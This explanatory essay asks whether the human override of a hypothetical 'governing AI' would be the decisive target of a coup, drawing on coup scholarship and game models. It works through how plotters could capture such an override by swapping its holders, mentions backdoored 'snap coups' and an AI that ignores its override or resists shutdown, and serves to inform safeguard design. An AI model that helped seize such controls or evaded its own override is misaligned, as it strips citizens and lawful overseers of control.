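# The override of a governing AI as the target of a coup

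## What a coup is and what an override of a governing AI is

A governing AI is an AI system that makes or carries out a large share of a state's decisions. An override is the recognised power of humans to stop, correct, redirect or replace such a system. A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to take control of its government. If a state hands much of its work to one AI and gives a group of people command of it, controlling that group may become the most direct way to seize power. Political scientists have studied coups for decades, but nobody has observed one in a state run by an AI. Any analysis therefore has to rely on past coups, struggles over other kinds of control, and reasoning about how far the comparison holds.

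### Coups and their neighbours

The best-known account of coups is *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968 by Edward Luttwak, a strategist who has advised the US Department of Defense. The revised edition (Luttwak, 2016) defines a coup as the "infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to cut the government off from everything else it commands. Quinlivan (1999), who studied how rulers protect themselves against being overthrown this way, credited the book with shaping nearly everyone's thinking about coups.

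Luttwak's account depends on civil servants, soldiers and police staying in their posts when the politicians change. They work in departments with standard procedures and clear chains of command, and they normally carry out orders that come from the right source at the right level. Luttwak compares the state to a machine. Plotters seize a few parts and use them to control the rest, which works only so far as the state really does run like a machine. In the most advanced countries, he adds, officials judge for themselves whether an order is proper, so a coup there is very difficult.

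Scholars who count coups need a stricter test. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier datasets and kept only illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. "Illegal" excludes lawful pressure, such as a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister in 2008 that he should step down. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments have reasons to invent. They count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. They concede that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it settles awkward cases such as the 1991 Soviet coup, which counts as a failure because the plotters deposed President Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days.

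International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that works on democracy, describes the same three elements (a perpetrator from within the state, the chief executive as target, and illegal tactics) and notes that international law has no definitive statement of what a coup is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a playbook for American policymakers, counts more than 490 attempted coups since 1950.

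Unlike a coup, a revolution is carried out by masses of people, uncoordinated at first, who set out to change the social and political order as well as the leaders. A civil war is open fighting between parts of the armed forces or the population. Coup plotters do without crowds or large-scale combat because, in Luttwak's account, their power comes from the state itself. These categories are harder to separate in practice. Powell and Thyne had to discard 153 cases of insurgent fighting that earlier lists had counted as coups, and another 43 events that were popular protests.

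In a self-coup, someone who already leads the government seizes unlawful powers. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) compiles 147 verified cases from 1950 to 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Tunisia in 2021 as a successful self-coup and Peru in 2022 as a failed one. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups because the leader makes the attempt. Anyone designing an override has to account for them, because a president who already holds the override alone does not need to capture it.

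The requirement that plotters unseat the chief executive is also a problem. In December 1964 military leaders in South Vietnam dissolved the High National Council and arrested politicians, but they did not try to remove President Phan Khac Suu, so Powell and Thyne do not count the episode. People who had captured an AI that ran most of the government might also prefer to leave the president in office. Control of the government is the better test for this subject, and it is closer to Luttwak's. Under the current wording on the dataset's page, which Powell maintains, a coup is successful if the perpetrators "or their agents" hold power for the week, and a captured AI would fit the word "agents" fairly well.

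The definition also needs a rule for outsiders. Powell and Thyne include the 1953 overthrow of the Iranian prime minister Mohammad Mosaddeq, which Iranians carried out with CIA backing, but exclude the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in 1979. By the same reasoning, a foreign intelligence service that broke into an override for its own government would be attacking another state, while one that did so to help a local general would be supporting a coup. Engineers who maintain the AI under contract hold no office, but they work in a critical segment of the apparatus, so it makes sense to treat them as insiders.

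### A state that runs on one system

In a hypothetical republic of ten million people with a parliament and an elected president, an AI system called the steward assesses and collects taxes. It also schedules the ports, fuel deliveries and hospital supplies, and decides where the police patrol and which reports they answer first. It flies the air force's drones and plans supply for the rest of the armed forces, though human officers still command the infantry. Parliament passes laws and ministers set priorities, but few officials remain who could collect a tax or route a tanker without the steward.

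No such state exists. The example is meant to show the parts, not to predict that a state will take this form.

The steward can raise the question of a coup without being smarter than everyone in the republic, because so much of the state's work passes through it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers the more extreme case of an artificial authority far more capable than any human institution. He argues that theories of government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental abilities. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can watch the bank, judge its record and take the power back. Rost warns that this relation may reverse with a superintelligent agent, since the agent would understand the legislature far better than the legislature understood it.

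The closest existing thing to a written chain of command over an AI comes from a private company, Anthropic, which has published a "constitution" of more than 20,000 words for its AI model Claude. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that it makes the company's "legitimate decision-making processes" the final authority, above the businesses that deploy the model and the people who use it. The word "legitimate" is important. Even when the final authority is named, someone still has to check that a given instruction really comes from it, and coup plotters take advantage when that check is missing or fails.

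### The parts of the override

The override of a governing AI consists of at least seven powers, and a state could give each of them to different people.

| Part | What it would mean in the republic | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Switch the steward off, everywhere or in one department | Stop |
| Restrict | Bar it from armed flights, or cap what it may spend | Stop |
| Return to an earlier version | Put last spring's steward back in service | Depends on who chooses the version |
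| Give new instructions | Order it to move patrols from the harbour to the parliament square | Redirect |
| Retrain | Alter its general behaviour, so that the change lasts without further orders | Redirect |
| Replace | Install a different system in its place | Redirect |
| Change the holders | Add or remove people whose consent counts | Redirect, and it reaches all the others |

Stop power can only halt or restrict the AI, while redirect power can give it new goals, rules or masters. The power to restore an earlier version can work like either one. If the holders (the people or bodies whose consent counts) can restore only the last version that all of them approved, it is nearly a stop power. If one of them can restore any version from the archive, including one with looser rules about force, it is in effect a redirect power.

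*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, reliably achieve them, and reset them later. This definition shows why the difference between stop power and redirect power matters. Someone with only stop power over the steward can wreck other people's plans, or threaten to, but only someone with redirect power can make the steward collect a tax or move a patrol. The paper also argues that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, with higher goals governing the lower ones that serve them.

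The power to change the holders is at the top level. Suppose the republic's law requires five of nine holders (5 of 9) to agree before anyone uses any part of the override, but for convenience the president's chief of staff keeps the list of holders and can amend it alone. One evening he replaces five of the holders with friends, who approve new instructions for the police and the drones. The four remaining original holders try to halt the steward but are one vote short. Every request that night passes the 5 of 9 check, but the check gives no protection because one person can choose the holders.

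In general, if using a part of the override takes *k* consents and changing its holders takes *r*, plotters need only the smaller number, min(*k*, *r*). In the republic that is min(5, 1), or one person. A waiting period before new holders take office would help, because the old ones could still act in the meantime. If plotters instead issue one false instruction but cannot change the list of holders, the nine holders can cancel the order the next morning, halt the steward or bring back the previous version.

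Whoever can retrain the steward might train it to ignore certain holders, and whoever can replace it might install a system that obeys a different list of holders. Either would change who is in control without changing the original list. The power to change the list remains the highest power only if something outside the steward keeps and enforces the list, and if the thresholds for retraining and replacement are at least as high as the threshold for changing holders.

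Rost requires that identifiable human institutions have the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, that they have the abilities needed to use it, and that a technical guarantee back the legal right. Nine ordinary officials can probably tell when to shut down a port scheduler that is sending food to the wrong city, but they cannot tell by inspection whether a retrained steward is sound. They will ask the engineers, who will then hold part of the override in practice, regardless of the statute.

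### Why anyone wants an override

Leaving out the override is attractive because plotters would have no override to seize, but the republic would then have no remedy when the governing AI goes wrong.

A governing AI could go wrong in two different ways. It might make a mistake, such as doubling the assessed income of every fishing family on the coast because of a faulty data feed. Or it might pursue a badly chosen goal. If a minister tells it to reduce reported crime, it might learn to send patrols where they discourage people from reporting. Every figure on the minister's screen would then improve, and the AI's own measures would not reveal a fault. Someone outside has to notice the harm and have the power to change the goal. Simply halting the AI would stop the good patrols as well as the bad ones.

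Developers take this seriously even in systems far less powerful than the steward. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic puts safety, by which it chiefly means not undermining legitimate human oversight, ahead of the model's own ethical judgement, mainly because it worries that its attempts to instil good values will fail. An override is a safeguard against that kind of failure, but it is less certain that it would work. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with shutdown and with changes to its goals even where it has incentives to resist, and Rost describes it as an open question whether anyone can achieve this in a system capable enough to resist.

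A perfectly accurate steward would not settle the matter either. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who named the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring that whoever knows best has the right to rule. Rost also draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, however kindly that person behaves. On Pettit's view, citizens of the republic need effective means to contest the steward even in years when it makes no errors.

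*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes compulsory human override in high-stakes domains, along with sunset clauses, under which an AI's authority to decide lapses unless someone renews it, as emergency powers do. Because the AI would stop by default, plotters who had captured the steward would have to win each renewal as well as block each attempt to halt the AI. The idea is sensible where a state can manage without its AI for a while. In the republic, a lapse would close the ports, so parliament would probably renew the AI's authority on almost any terms.

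So abolishing the override would remove the risk that somebody seizes it, but a steward that was mistaken or had the wrong goals could then go on governing the republic with nobody able to correct it.

### The question and three possible answers

A target is decisive if capturing it alone is enough for a coup to succeed. Would the override of a governing AI be such a target?

The power to redirect a governing AI might be all that plotters need. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system could subvert any existing political or military authority. Its example is a backdoor planted by a cyberattack or by an engineer. This assumes a system strong enough to overcome everyone else at once. The republic's steward has drones and the tax rolls, but human officers command the infantry, and the snap-coup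 argument doesn't establish that they would lose.

The override might instead be one target among several. Plotters would still need some of the things that plotters have always needed, starting with soldiers who obey them or at least stay in barracks.

Capturing the steward might instead change little. Luttwak thought that a coup in Britain could be carried out but would not last, because the public and the bureaucracy understand the legal basis of government and would act to restore a legitimate one. People in the republic might likewise refuse orders from a captured steward. Luttwak thought this protection could be lost. He described France in 1958, after two decades of war and constant changes of government, as politically inert and ripe for a coup, and he named severe economic crisis, a long or lost war and chronic instability as the common causes of such weakness. Automation would also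 weaken the protection, because staff at a tax office can refuse an unlawful order, but few people work in the republic's tax offices. Unless the steward itself reliably rejects unlawful instructions, the refusals would have to come from the infantry, the courts and public protest.

The number of people who hold the override affects all three answers. Luttwak distinguished the coup from the older palace revolution, in which insiders manipulated, captured or killed the ruler in states whose officials were the ruler's own servants. An override with a single holder would bring those conditions back, since the steward would serve whoever could control, impersonate or replace that person.

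## What coup plotters seize, and why

In a palace revolution, the plotters had to seize only the ruler. A state with ministries, an army, railways and a national broadcaster has far more parts than a small group can hold at once, so plotters have to choose among them. Writers have disagreed for almost a century about which parts matter most and why.

### Malaparte's technicians

In *Coup d'Etat* (1931), the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte compared eight attempts to take power and argued that governments and revolutionaries alike misunderstood where the power of a modern state lay. His chief example is the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd in October 1917, which he tells partly as a dialogue. The provisional government has posted guards around the ministries and the palace, but Leon Trotsky, who directs the rising, cares more about the telephone and telegraph exchanges, the railway stations and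 the offices that run the city's technical services. When a colleague objects that the Bolsheviks cannot win without the trade unions and a general strike, Trotsky replies that an insurrection is an engine that only technical experts can start or stop.

Malaparte also looked at failed coups. In March 1920 mutinous troops installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor in Berlin. They held the government quarter, but a general strike stopped the trains and the power supply, and Kapp gave up after four days. In the chapter reprinted as Tikhanov Library's *Wolfgang Kapp*, Malaparte wrote that the plotters of those years had an out-of-date idea of what capturing a state meant, and so fought where even a weak government could defend itself. The strike points to a limit of his theory, since anyone who occupied a power station in 1920 still needed its staff to come to work.

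Malaparte's version of 1917 also needs caution. Trotsky, who called him a "fascist theoretician", gave conspiracy a smaller part in his own account. He held that a minority may prepare an insurrection that the majority wants, and that a rising occasionally succeeds with no conspiracy at all. He thought something close to that had happened in February 1917, when part of the army joined the crowds. By October much of the Petrograd garrison would no longer fight for the government, so the exchanges may have fallen quickly because few people would defend them, however skilled the men who took them were.

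### Luttwak's reason for taking bridges and telephones

Luttwak told the interviewer Jon Baskin that he had just read Malaparte when an editor persuaded him to write a book. He considered Malaparte's work an essay on Mussolini and decided to write a manual instead. He was then a political consultant to oil companies, and he constantly heard about past and possible coups from exiles in Beirut, including an ousted chief of Syrian military intelligence. This gave him rich material, though much of it came from people telling their own stories. He added illustrations from more than 300 attempts in 70 countries since 1945, according to the 1969 *Kirkus Reviews* notice of *Coup d'Etat*.

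In Luttwak's account, the plotters are few because recruiting widely would expose the plot. When the coup begins, most of the armed forces therefore either support the government or know nothing about the plot, and Luttwak thought that even one loyal formation could defeat the attempt. Since the plotters can't fight everyone, they try to keep the other forces from learning what is happening, talking to one another or moving. Each of his physical targets serves one of these purposes. By holding the broadcaster and the telephone exchange, the plotters can cut the government off from its supporters. They can control who enters the capital by holding the bridges, the main junctions and the airport. Command posts are also targets because troops who receive no orders usually stay where they are.

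Luttwak ranked the leader of the government above any building as a target. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, checked this advice against 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 193 succeeded. With other factors held at typical values, he estimates that plotters who captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, compared with about 25% for those who did not. Better-organised plots would tend both to capture the leader and to succeed, which may explain part of the gap, but the relationship holds when he controls for whether a general led the attempt. The leader may be the best single target in the historical record, but on the same estimate about one attempt in six fails even with the leader in custody.

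In one of his cases, rebels seized several of the listed buildings but still failed. In November 1960, rebel officers in Saigon took the broadcasting stations, occupied the army headquarters and closed the airport. The palace guard kept them away from South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, and his aides appealed to two infantry divisions outside the city. The divisions came and surrounded the rebels, who had not cut off communications from the palace, the one place from which a call for help would be believed.

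These methods suit only certain states. Kirkus Reviews lists Luttwak's preconditions as economic backwardness, politics confined to a few people, centralised government and substantial freedom from foreign control. His theory of targets depends most on centralisation. If every important order passes through the capital, a group that holds a few points there can command the rest of the country or at least keep it quiet. In a federation, other centres can go on acting. Luttwak reminded Baskin that American governors control the National Guard. Poverty and narrow participation matter because they leave most people passive while one powerful group displaces another. A government with a foreign protector is safer because the protector may send troops to restore it.

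Rulers can use the same analysis to prevent coups. Luttwak believes, though he admits it sounds immodest, that coups became rarer partly because his book showed governments which steps to block, for example by giving the army, navy and air force separate headquarters. He mentioned a participant in Philippine coups who told him of using the book for prevention. This is weak evidence that the book contributed to a worldwide decline with many possible causes.

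In the new preface to the 2016 edition, Luttwak wrote that plotters could not expect to gain much by seizing "the radio station", a classic target, in part because even a very small country might now have a dozen broadcasters. Charles Glass, who reviewed the edition for the *Times Literary Supplement*, took Luttwak to mean that plotters must now control more than the central television station. If plotters take one station to keep news from loyal forces, the other eleven can still report it. But plotters also take stations to broadcast their own message, and Naunihal Singh built his theory on that use.

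### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail once they have begun. Orbach, a historian of military plots, describes two explanations that Singh rejects in a review titled *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). The first, which Singh attributes to Luttwak, is that a coup is a battle won by the more competent side. The second is that a coup is an election among officers, won by the more popular side.

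Singh objects to the battle view because, he says, both sides belong to the same nation and want to rule it, so they hold back from using their full force. When one side starts to lose, it usually surrenders or flees. He disputes the election view by citing officers in Ghana, most of whom told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose. They wanted to end up with the winners, and they felt responsible for their soldiers. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that this would explain why coups are rarely bloody, since an officer won't sacrifice his soldiers for a cause he thinks is lost.

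Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted by the political science site Good Authority. Depending on what he expects the rest of the army to do, an officer may go along with plotters he detests or stay loyal even though he sympathises with them.

He assembled a dataset of all known military coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, a period in which 80% of the countries of sub-Saharan Africa, 67% of those in Latin America and 50% of those in Asia had at least one. He also spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and he studied the Soviet attempt of 1991 as a hard case for his theory. The Soviet plotters had far more force than their opponents and the backing of the top commanders. But Boris Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters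 were isolated old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and they cancelled the attack on the parliament at the last moment.

Singh calls what successful plotters do "making a fact". Sutton (2016), in a review that shares the book's title, *Seizing Power*, describes it as a bluff aimed at senior officers. The plotters announce that most of the army has already joined them. Officers who believe this go along with the coup, and the announcement comes true. The government can make a fact too. Singh told the radio programme On the Media that King Juan Carlos of Spain defeated the 1981 coup by appearing on television in military uniform to oppose it.

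On this theory, the message must be public. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups*, Singh explains that a broadcast reaches everyone at the same time, so each commander knows that the others have heard it. When Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó appealed to the army in 2019, a commander who saw his tweet could not tell how many colleagues had seen it. Many would have avoided following Guaidó, since that could attract the attention of military intelligence.

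Luttwak and Singh therefore name many of the same targets but give different reasons for seizing them. Luttwak includes airports because loyal troops could arrive through them, while Singh includes them because they are where the country meets the outside world, so holding them shows onlookers who is in charge. Singh gives the parliament building no tactical value and compares taking it to replacing one flag with another. Changes in technology can therefore affect one account more than the other. A new military road might make Luttwak's bridge useless without altering anything Singh cares about, but a new way of addressing the whole army at once would matter a great deal to Singh.

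Singh also finds that coup attempts led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. Generals can use their connections to control what other officers hear and believe. Matthews, using different data, also finds that plots led by generals do better. But Sutton points out that the statistical case rests on only two correlates, rank and the outcomes of earlier coups, and that rank is ambiguous evidence. A general also commands more troops than a captain, so the battle view predicts the same pattern.

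### A game with a hundred units

A small example helps to separate the effect of expectations from the effect of force. Suppose an army has 100 equal units, each with its own commander, and a coup succeeds if at least 40 units join. The commanders decide separately and at the same moment, with these payoffs:

| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 1 | −4 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

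Suppose a commander gains 1 by joining a winning coup, loses 4 by joining a losing one, and gains nothing by staying out. If he estimates the chance of success at *p*, joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 on average, so he joins only if *p* is greater than 0.8. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) gives the general threshold as 1/(1 + *b*/*k*), where *b* is the benefit of joining a winning coup and *k* is the loss from joining a losing one. This is 0.8 when *b* = 1 and *k* = 4.

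If all the commanders know what the others will do, the game has two stable outcomes, and the same army with the same weapons and opinions can end up in either. When nobody joins, a commander who joined alone would lose 4, so nobody does. When all 100 join, a commander who stayed out would give up a gain of 1, so everyone joins. Anything in between is unstable. If 60 units have joined, the other 40 want to join too, and if 20 have joined, those 20 wish they hadn't.

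Now suppose a commander is unsure, and thinks each of the other 99 will join with some probability, independently of the rest. He needs at least 39 of them. At a probability of 40%, the coup succeeds about 59% of the time and he stays out. At 45%, it succeeds about 89% of the time and he joins. His decision changes at about 43%. A small change in what he expects of his colleagues reverses his decision, although he has learned nothing new about the government or the plotters' cause.

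A broadcast can determine whether a coup gains support. Suppose each of 100 commanders initially thinks the others have a 20% chance of joining, so all of them stay out. The plotters then announce on national television that the army is with them. Even if nobody fully believes the announcement, all 100 join if each commander now puts his colleagues' chance of joining above 43% and expects them to make the same estimate about him. A private message would be less effective, even if every unit received it, because a commander who thought only 30 others had read it would count on at most 31 units, including his own, and would stay in barracks.

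Without a public signal, people must form their expectations another way. Baker and colleagues model this with a global game, in which each person has a slightly different private impression of how strong the regime is. That small amount of uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome. When the private impressions are very accurate, the coup succeeds only if the share of participants it needs is at most *b*/(*b* + *k*), which is one fifth for these payoffs. A coup that needs 40 units out of 100 therefore fails.

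A commander who is exactly undecided can't tell whether his impression is more or less favourable than his colleagues', so he treats every number of joiners from none to all as equally likely. That gives a 60% chance of reaching 40, but he requires 80%. If the penalty for joining a failed coup fell from 4 to 1, he would require only 50%, and the whole army would join. The penalty matters much more here than in the example with independent guesses, where the same reduction would lower the tipping point only from 43% to about 39%. How well punishment protects a government therefore depends on how commanders form their expectations.

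Baker and colleagues also fit their model to records from about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. In 376 of the 839 country-years with at least one attempt, an attempt succeeded. They sort the attempts by breadth of support. Of the 82 attempts with broad popular support, 71 succeeded (87%), as did 305 of the 559 with intermediate support (55%). None of the 198 recorded as conspiratorial succeeded, but that result deserves little weight, because a plot that the government uncovers early will look like a conspiracy in any record. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that laboratory experiments have given only limited support to global games' predictions about which outcome people choose.

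The example is greatly simplified. A tank battalion in the capital matters more than a garrison on a distant border, and commanders who went to the same academy don't decide independently. Each commander must also guess what the others will do, which would not be true if a single AI controlled all the units.

### Two attempts that reached the television station

In July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken power. According to the Strategy Bridge review, soldiers also took over the news channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. They did not capture Erdoğan, who addressed the nation by mobile phone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, all the major opposition parties denounced the attempt, and it collapsed.

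Rabinowitz treats Turkey's 2016 coup attempt as evidence against Singh, because the plotters controlled national media and still lost. Singh told On the Media that it was a textbook failure of a different sort. The plotters left CNN Türk on the air long enough for Erdoğan to appear on it, and shut it down only afterwards. They had a newscaster, not a general, read their statement, so viewers could not tell who was behind the coup. A general who appears on air risks his life, which gives other officers a reason to think he expects to win.

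Both readings fit the facts, which is a weakness in the theory, because after any failed coup that included a broadcast, someone can find a fault in the broadcast. Singh, for example, attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's widely supported attempt in Venezuela to a garbled message. To test the claim properly, judges would have to rate the messages without knowing how the coups ended. The simpler idea that whoever holds the main station wins did fail in Turkey. Luttwak's approach explains that result at least as well as Singh's, because the leader was free and the plotters had left enough channels open for his supporters to hear him.

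The plotters who attempted a coup in Benin on 7 December 2025 avoided one of the Turkish mistakes. Soldiers appeared in person on state television, announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon, and named Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri as their leader. But they had not captured Talon. Within hours the interior minister declared in a video on social media that the armed forces had foiled the coup. Nigeria sent fighter jets and then troops at the Beninese government's request, and its presidency said the jets had helped drive the plotters out of the television station and a military camp. Talon spoke on television that evening.

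Singh's theory can account for a good part of this. A lieutenant colonel is a middle-ranking officer, and officers who had heard the plotters claim victory soon heard a minister claim the opposite. Luttwak's precondition about foreign control accounts better for the Nigerian jets. In the game's terms, a commander who expected a neighbouring air force to intervene would conclude that the coup needed many more than 40 units, or that no number would be enough. Loyal units were already resisting when the Nigerians arrived, so it's hard to say how much the intervention changed the result, but it does mean that decisions made outside Benin's officer corps also counted.

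### Objections from other countries and other cases

Orbach accepts Singh's coordination theory in general but thinks it is too narrow. Singh's sample starts in 1950, so it leaves out interwar Europe, the Chinese coups of 1915 to 1937 and the Japanese coups of the 1930s, and it relies heavily on Africa and Latin America. Seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

Orbach's own cases also cast doubt on Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter. In the German plot of 20 July 1944, officers wavered while they were unsure whether Adolf Hitler was alive. Support fell away once they heard on the radio that he was, although the conspirators kept insisting that the army was with them. Their claim was not credible, because both sides assumed that soldiers steeped in Nazi ideology would not join a rebellion against a living Hitler. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers with more than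 a thousand soldiers occupied part of the city, and some senior generals leaned towards them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the rising. No general could oppose his order, because the country regarded him as divine.

These cases refine the theory more than they refute it. Officers in Tokyo still did what they expected others to do, but they based that expectation on a belief everyone already shared about whose word was final. If a person or office has that final word, an order from them may do what the plotters' broadcast does, and more reliably.

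Rabinowitz finds problems in Singh's evidence from Ghana. Singh argues that the 1967 coup attempt nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the message and spread confusion. But by his own account, it ended when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them, which suggests to Rabinowitz that military loyalty overcame good messaging. She also questions his inclusion of a 1975 purge by Ghana's ruler, a self-coup that most scholars would not count as a coup. Her broader objection is that Singh may have the order of causes wrong. Officers may already regard the government as illegitimate, making it easy for plotters to reach a microphone and be believed. In that case, the broadcast reveals support that already existed.

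Singh's claim that civilians hardly matter is also disputed. Orbach thinks the crowds in Turkey helped to defeat the coup. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature* describes civilians who supported coups. In Niger, a coalition of civil society groups brought out larger crowds for the July 2023 coup than earlier protests had drawn for the deposed president. A protest movement played a similar role after Mali's 2020 coup. Since those crowds came out after the soldiers had acted, they may have done more to keep the juntas in power than to put them there.

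### What formal models add about media and purges

In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, the audience that matters is the public. Their model has a ruler who may be good or bad, an officer who can attempt a coup, and citizens who decide whether to protest. The ruler chooses in advance how free the media will be, which sets the chance that citizens learn what kind of ruler he is. Free media increase the risk of a revolt against a bad ruler, but they also let citizens learn that a ruler is worth saving. An officer who expects citizens to bring the ruler back has less reason to attempt a coup.

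How free a press the ruler should allow depends on what people already think of him. If they think poorly of him and an officer is ready to strike, he gains from a freer press, because without good news nobody would come to his defence. His position is worse if the officer knows more about him than the public does, because citizens then take the coup itself as a sign that he was bad. The officer always strikes at a bad ruler and sometimes bluffs by removing a good one, so the ruler has to allow an even freer press to discourage him. The paper compares Nikita Khrushchev's fall in 1964, which the Soviet public learned of only when it was complete, with the 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, when a partly free press allowed protests to begin the same evening.

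Singh explains the same Soviet failure by what officers and plotters believed about each other. The two accounts are compatible, since officers also see crowds in the street, but they would lead a government to protect different things. A secure line to every garrison might be enough if officers are the audience, but if citizens are, the government needs independent media that people trust, and it has to tolerate them even when there is no coup.

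*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models coups as coordination within an elite. The winners purge those who backed the wrong side, so undecided people hurry to choose one. To add this to the 100-unit game, suppose that staying out of a successful coup now has a payoff of −2, because the new rulers dismiss or imprison those who did not help. Joining is then better than staying out if 5*p* − 4 is greater than −2*p*, which requires *p* to exceed only 4/7, or about 57%. An undecided commander who sees a 60% chance of reaching 40 units would have stayed out before, but now he joins, and so does everyone else, even without a broadcast.

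In Capozza's model, a reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters only up to a point. Purges harm those who carry them out, and joining a junta is not worthwhile if everyone fears it enough. He also gives no weight to numbers as such. Influence comes from arms, command and proximity to power, and he writes that "a mass mob is not a small coup". That is a reason to distrust the 100 equal units, because a few well-placed people may have more influence than dozens of distant commanders.

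Capozza also offers an explanation for why about half of all coups succeed even though attempts have become much rarer. Plotters choose when to act, and they act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being hanged. On this account, the success rate reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of how strong the governments were. This makes it hard to learn from history how much seizing a particular target helps. If seizing a certain building helped, plotters who could reach it would go ahead with plans that were weaker in other respects, and about half of them would still fail. The problem affects Matthews's figures on leaders less, because plotters usually find out whether they have caught the leader only after they have started.

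## How to judge whether the override would be the decisive target

A designer can judge a proposed override by asking whether capturing it would be enough for a coup, which would require five conditions. The AI would have to run enough of the state's armed force and administration, and it would have to obey whoever held the override. The override would have to work, and the new holder would have to be able to lock the others out. All of this would have to happen before anyone could react. If any condition fails, plotters who hold the override still need something else, and what they need depends on which condition failed.

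### Why each condition is needed

Plotters who capture an AI get only what the AI runs. Suppose the republic's steward collected taxes and scheduled the ports but flew no drones and directed no police. Whoever captured it could send ruinous tax bills to his opponents and keep fuel from unfriendly towns, which would give him money and a lot of leverage over a year or two. But he would still need soldiers to arrest the president on the night of the coup. How much of the state the AI must run for its override to be the decisive target depends on what the rest of the armed forces do, and the 100-unit game gives a way to estimate it.

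The override is the decisive target only if the AI also carries out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones. If the president's chief of staff puts five friends on the list of nine holders, a steward that checks only for five valid consents will send the police wherever the friends want them. A steward trained to check whether the change to the list was lawful, and to refuse orders that help anyone seize power, would not. The friends could then use the override to bargain but not to govern. They could probably still halt the steward, since few states would accept a system that resisted being switched off, and they could threaten to keep the ports shut until parliament gave way.

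An override can also exist in law but fail in practice. The engineers who knew the procedure may have retired, or the AI may be capable enough to pursue its own goals whatever the override's holders tell it. Plotters who seized the override would then gain no control over the AI. An AI that refuses unlawful orders still serves the lawful government, but one that ignores its override is beyond that government's control too. The plotters could still bluff. On Singh's account, a coup succeeds once officers believe that it has, so officers might go along with a general who announced that the AI now answered to him, at least until he had to prove it.

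Capture lasts only as long as nobody can undo it. If any one of the previous override holders can suspend the steward's new instructions, the plotters control it for only a few hours. They could do lasting damage in that time, such as detaining the cabinet, but officers who expect the lawful holders to regain control by morning have good reason to stay in barracks. A designer should also count those who can stop the steward without any formal place in the override, such as a power company that can cut off the data centre or a foreign supplier that can withdraw the model.

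Speed matters because institutions work slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on very rapid technological change, imagines the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper quotes Robert Kennedy's opinion that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. It argues that speeding up technology but not people is like slowing people down and leaving technology unchanged. A coup through an AI would in effect slow down parliaments and courts. The chief of staff needs one evening, but parliament cannot meet before morning and the constitutional court takes days to hear a case. A 72-hour waiting period for new holders of the override would give parliament time to meet. Plotters who control the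 AI but have lost the element of surprise face a standoff, with infantry on the move, strikes, and perhaps engineers on their way to the data centre.

The five conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the chance that all of them hold. An AI that runs more of the state gives whoever controls it more ways to shut other people out, and shutting them out removes those who would have reacted in time. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about 33% of the time if they were independent, but 80% of the time if they always held or failed together. It is therefore not very reassuring that one condition looks doubtful on its own. A designer needs to know whether it would still fail when the other four hold.

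The test also works for a self-coup, except that the president already has lawful control of the override. The remaining questions are whether the AI would obey an unlawful order from the president and whether anyone else could stop it in time.

### The argument that AI workers replace supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest argument that an AI could make supporters unnecessary. Every ruler, even a dictator, needs soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Because all of them can refuse, power stays spread across society. Military coups are so rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

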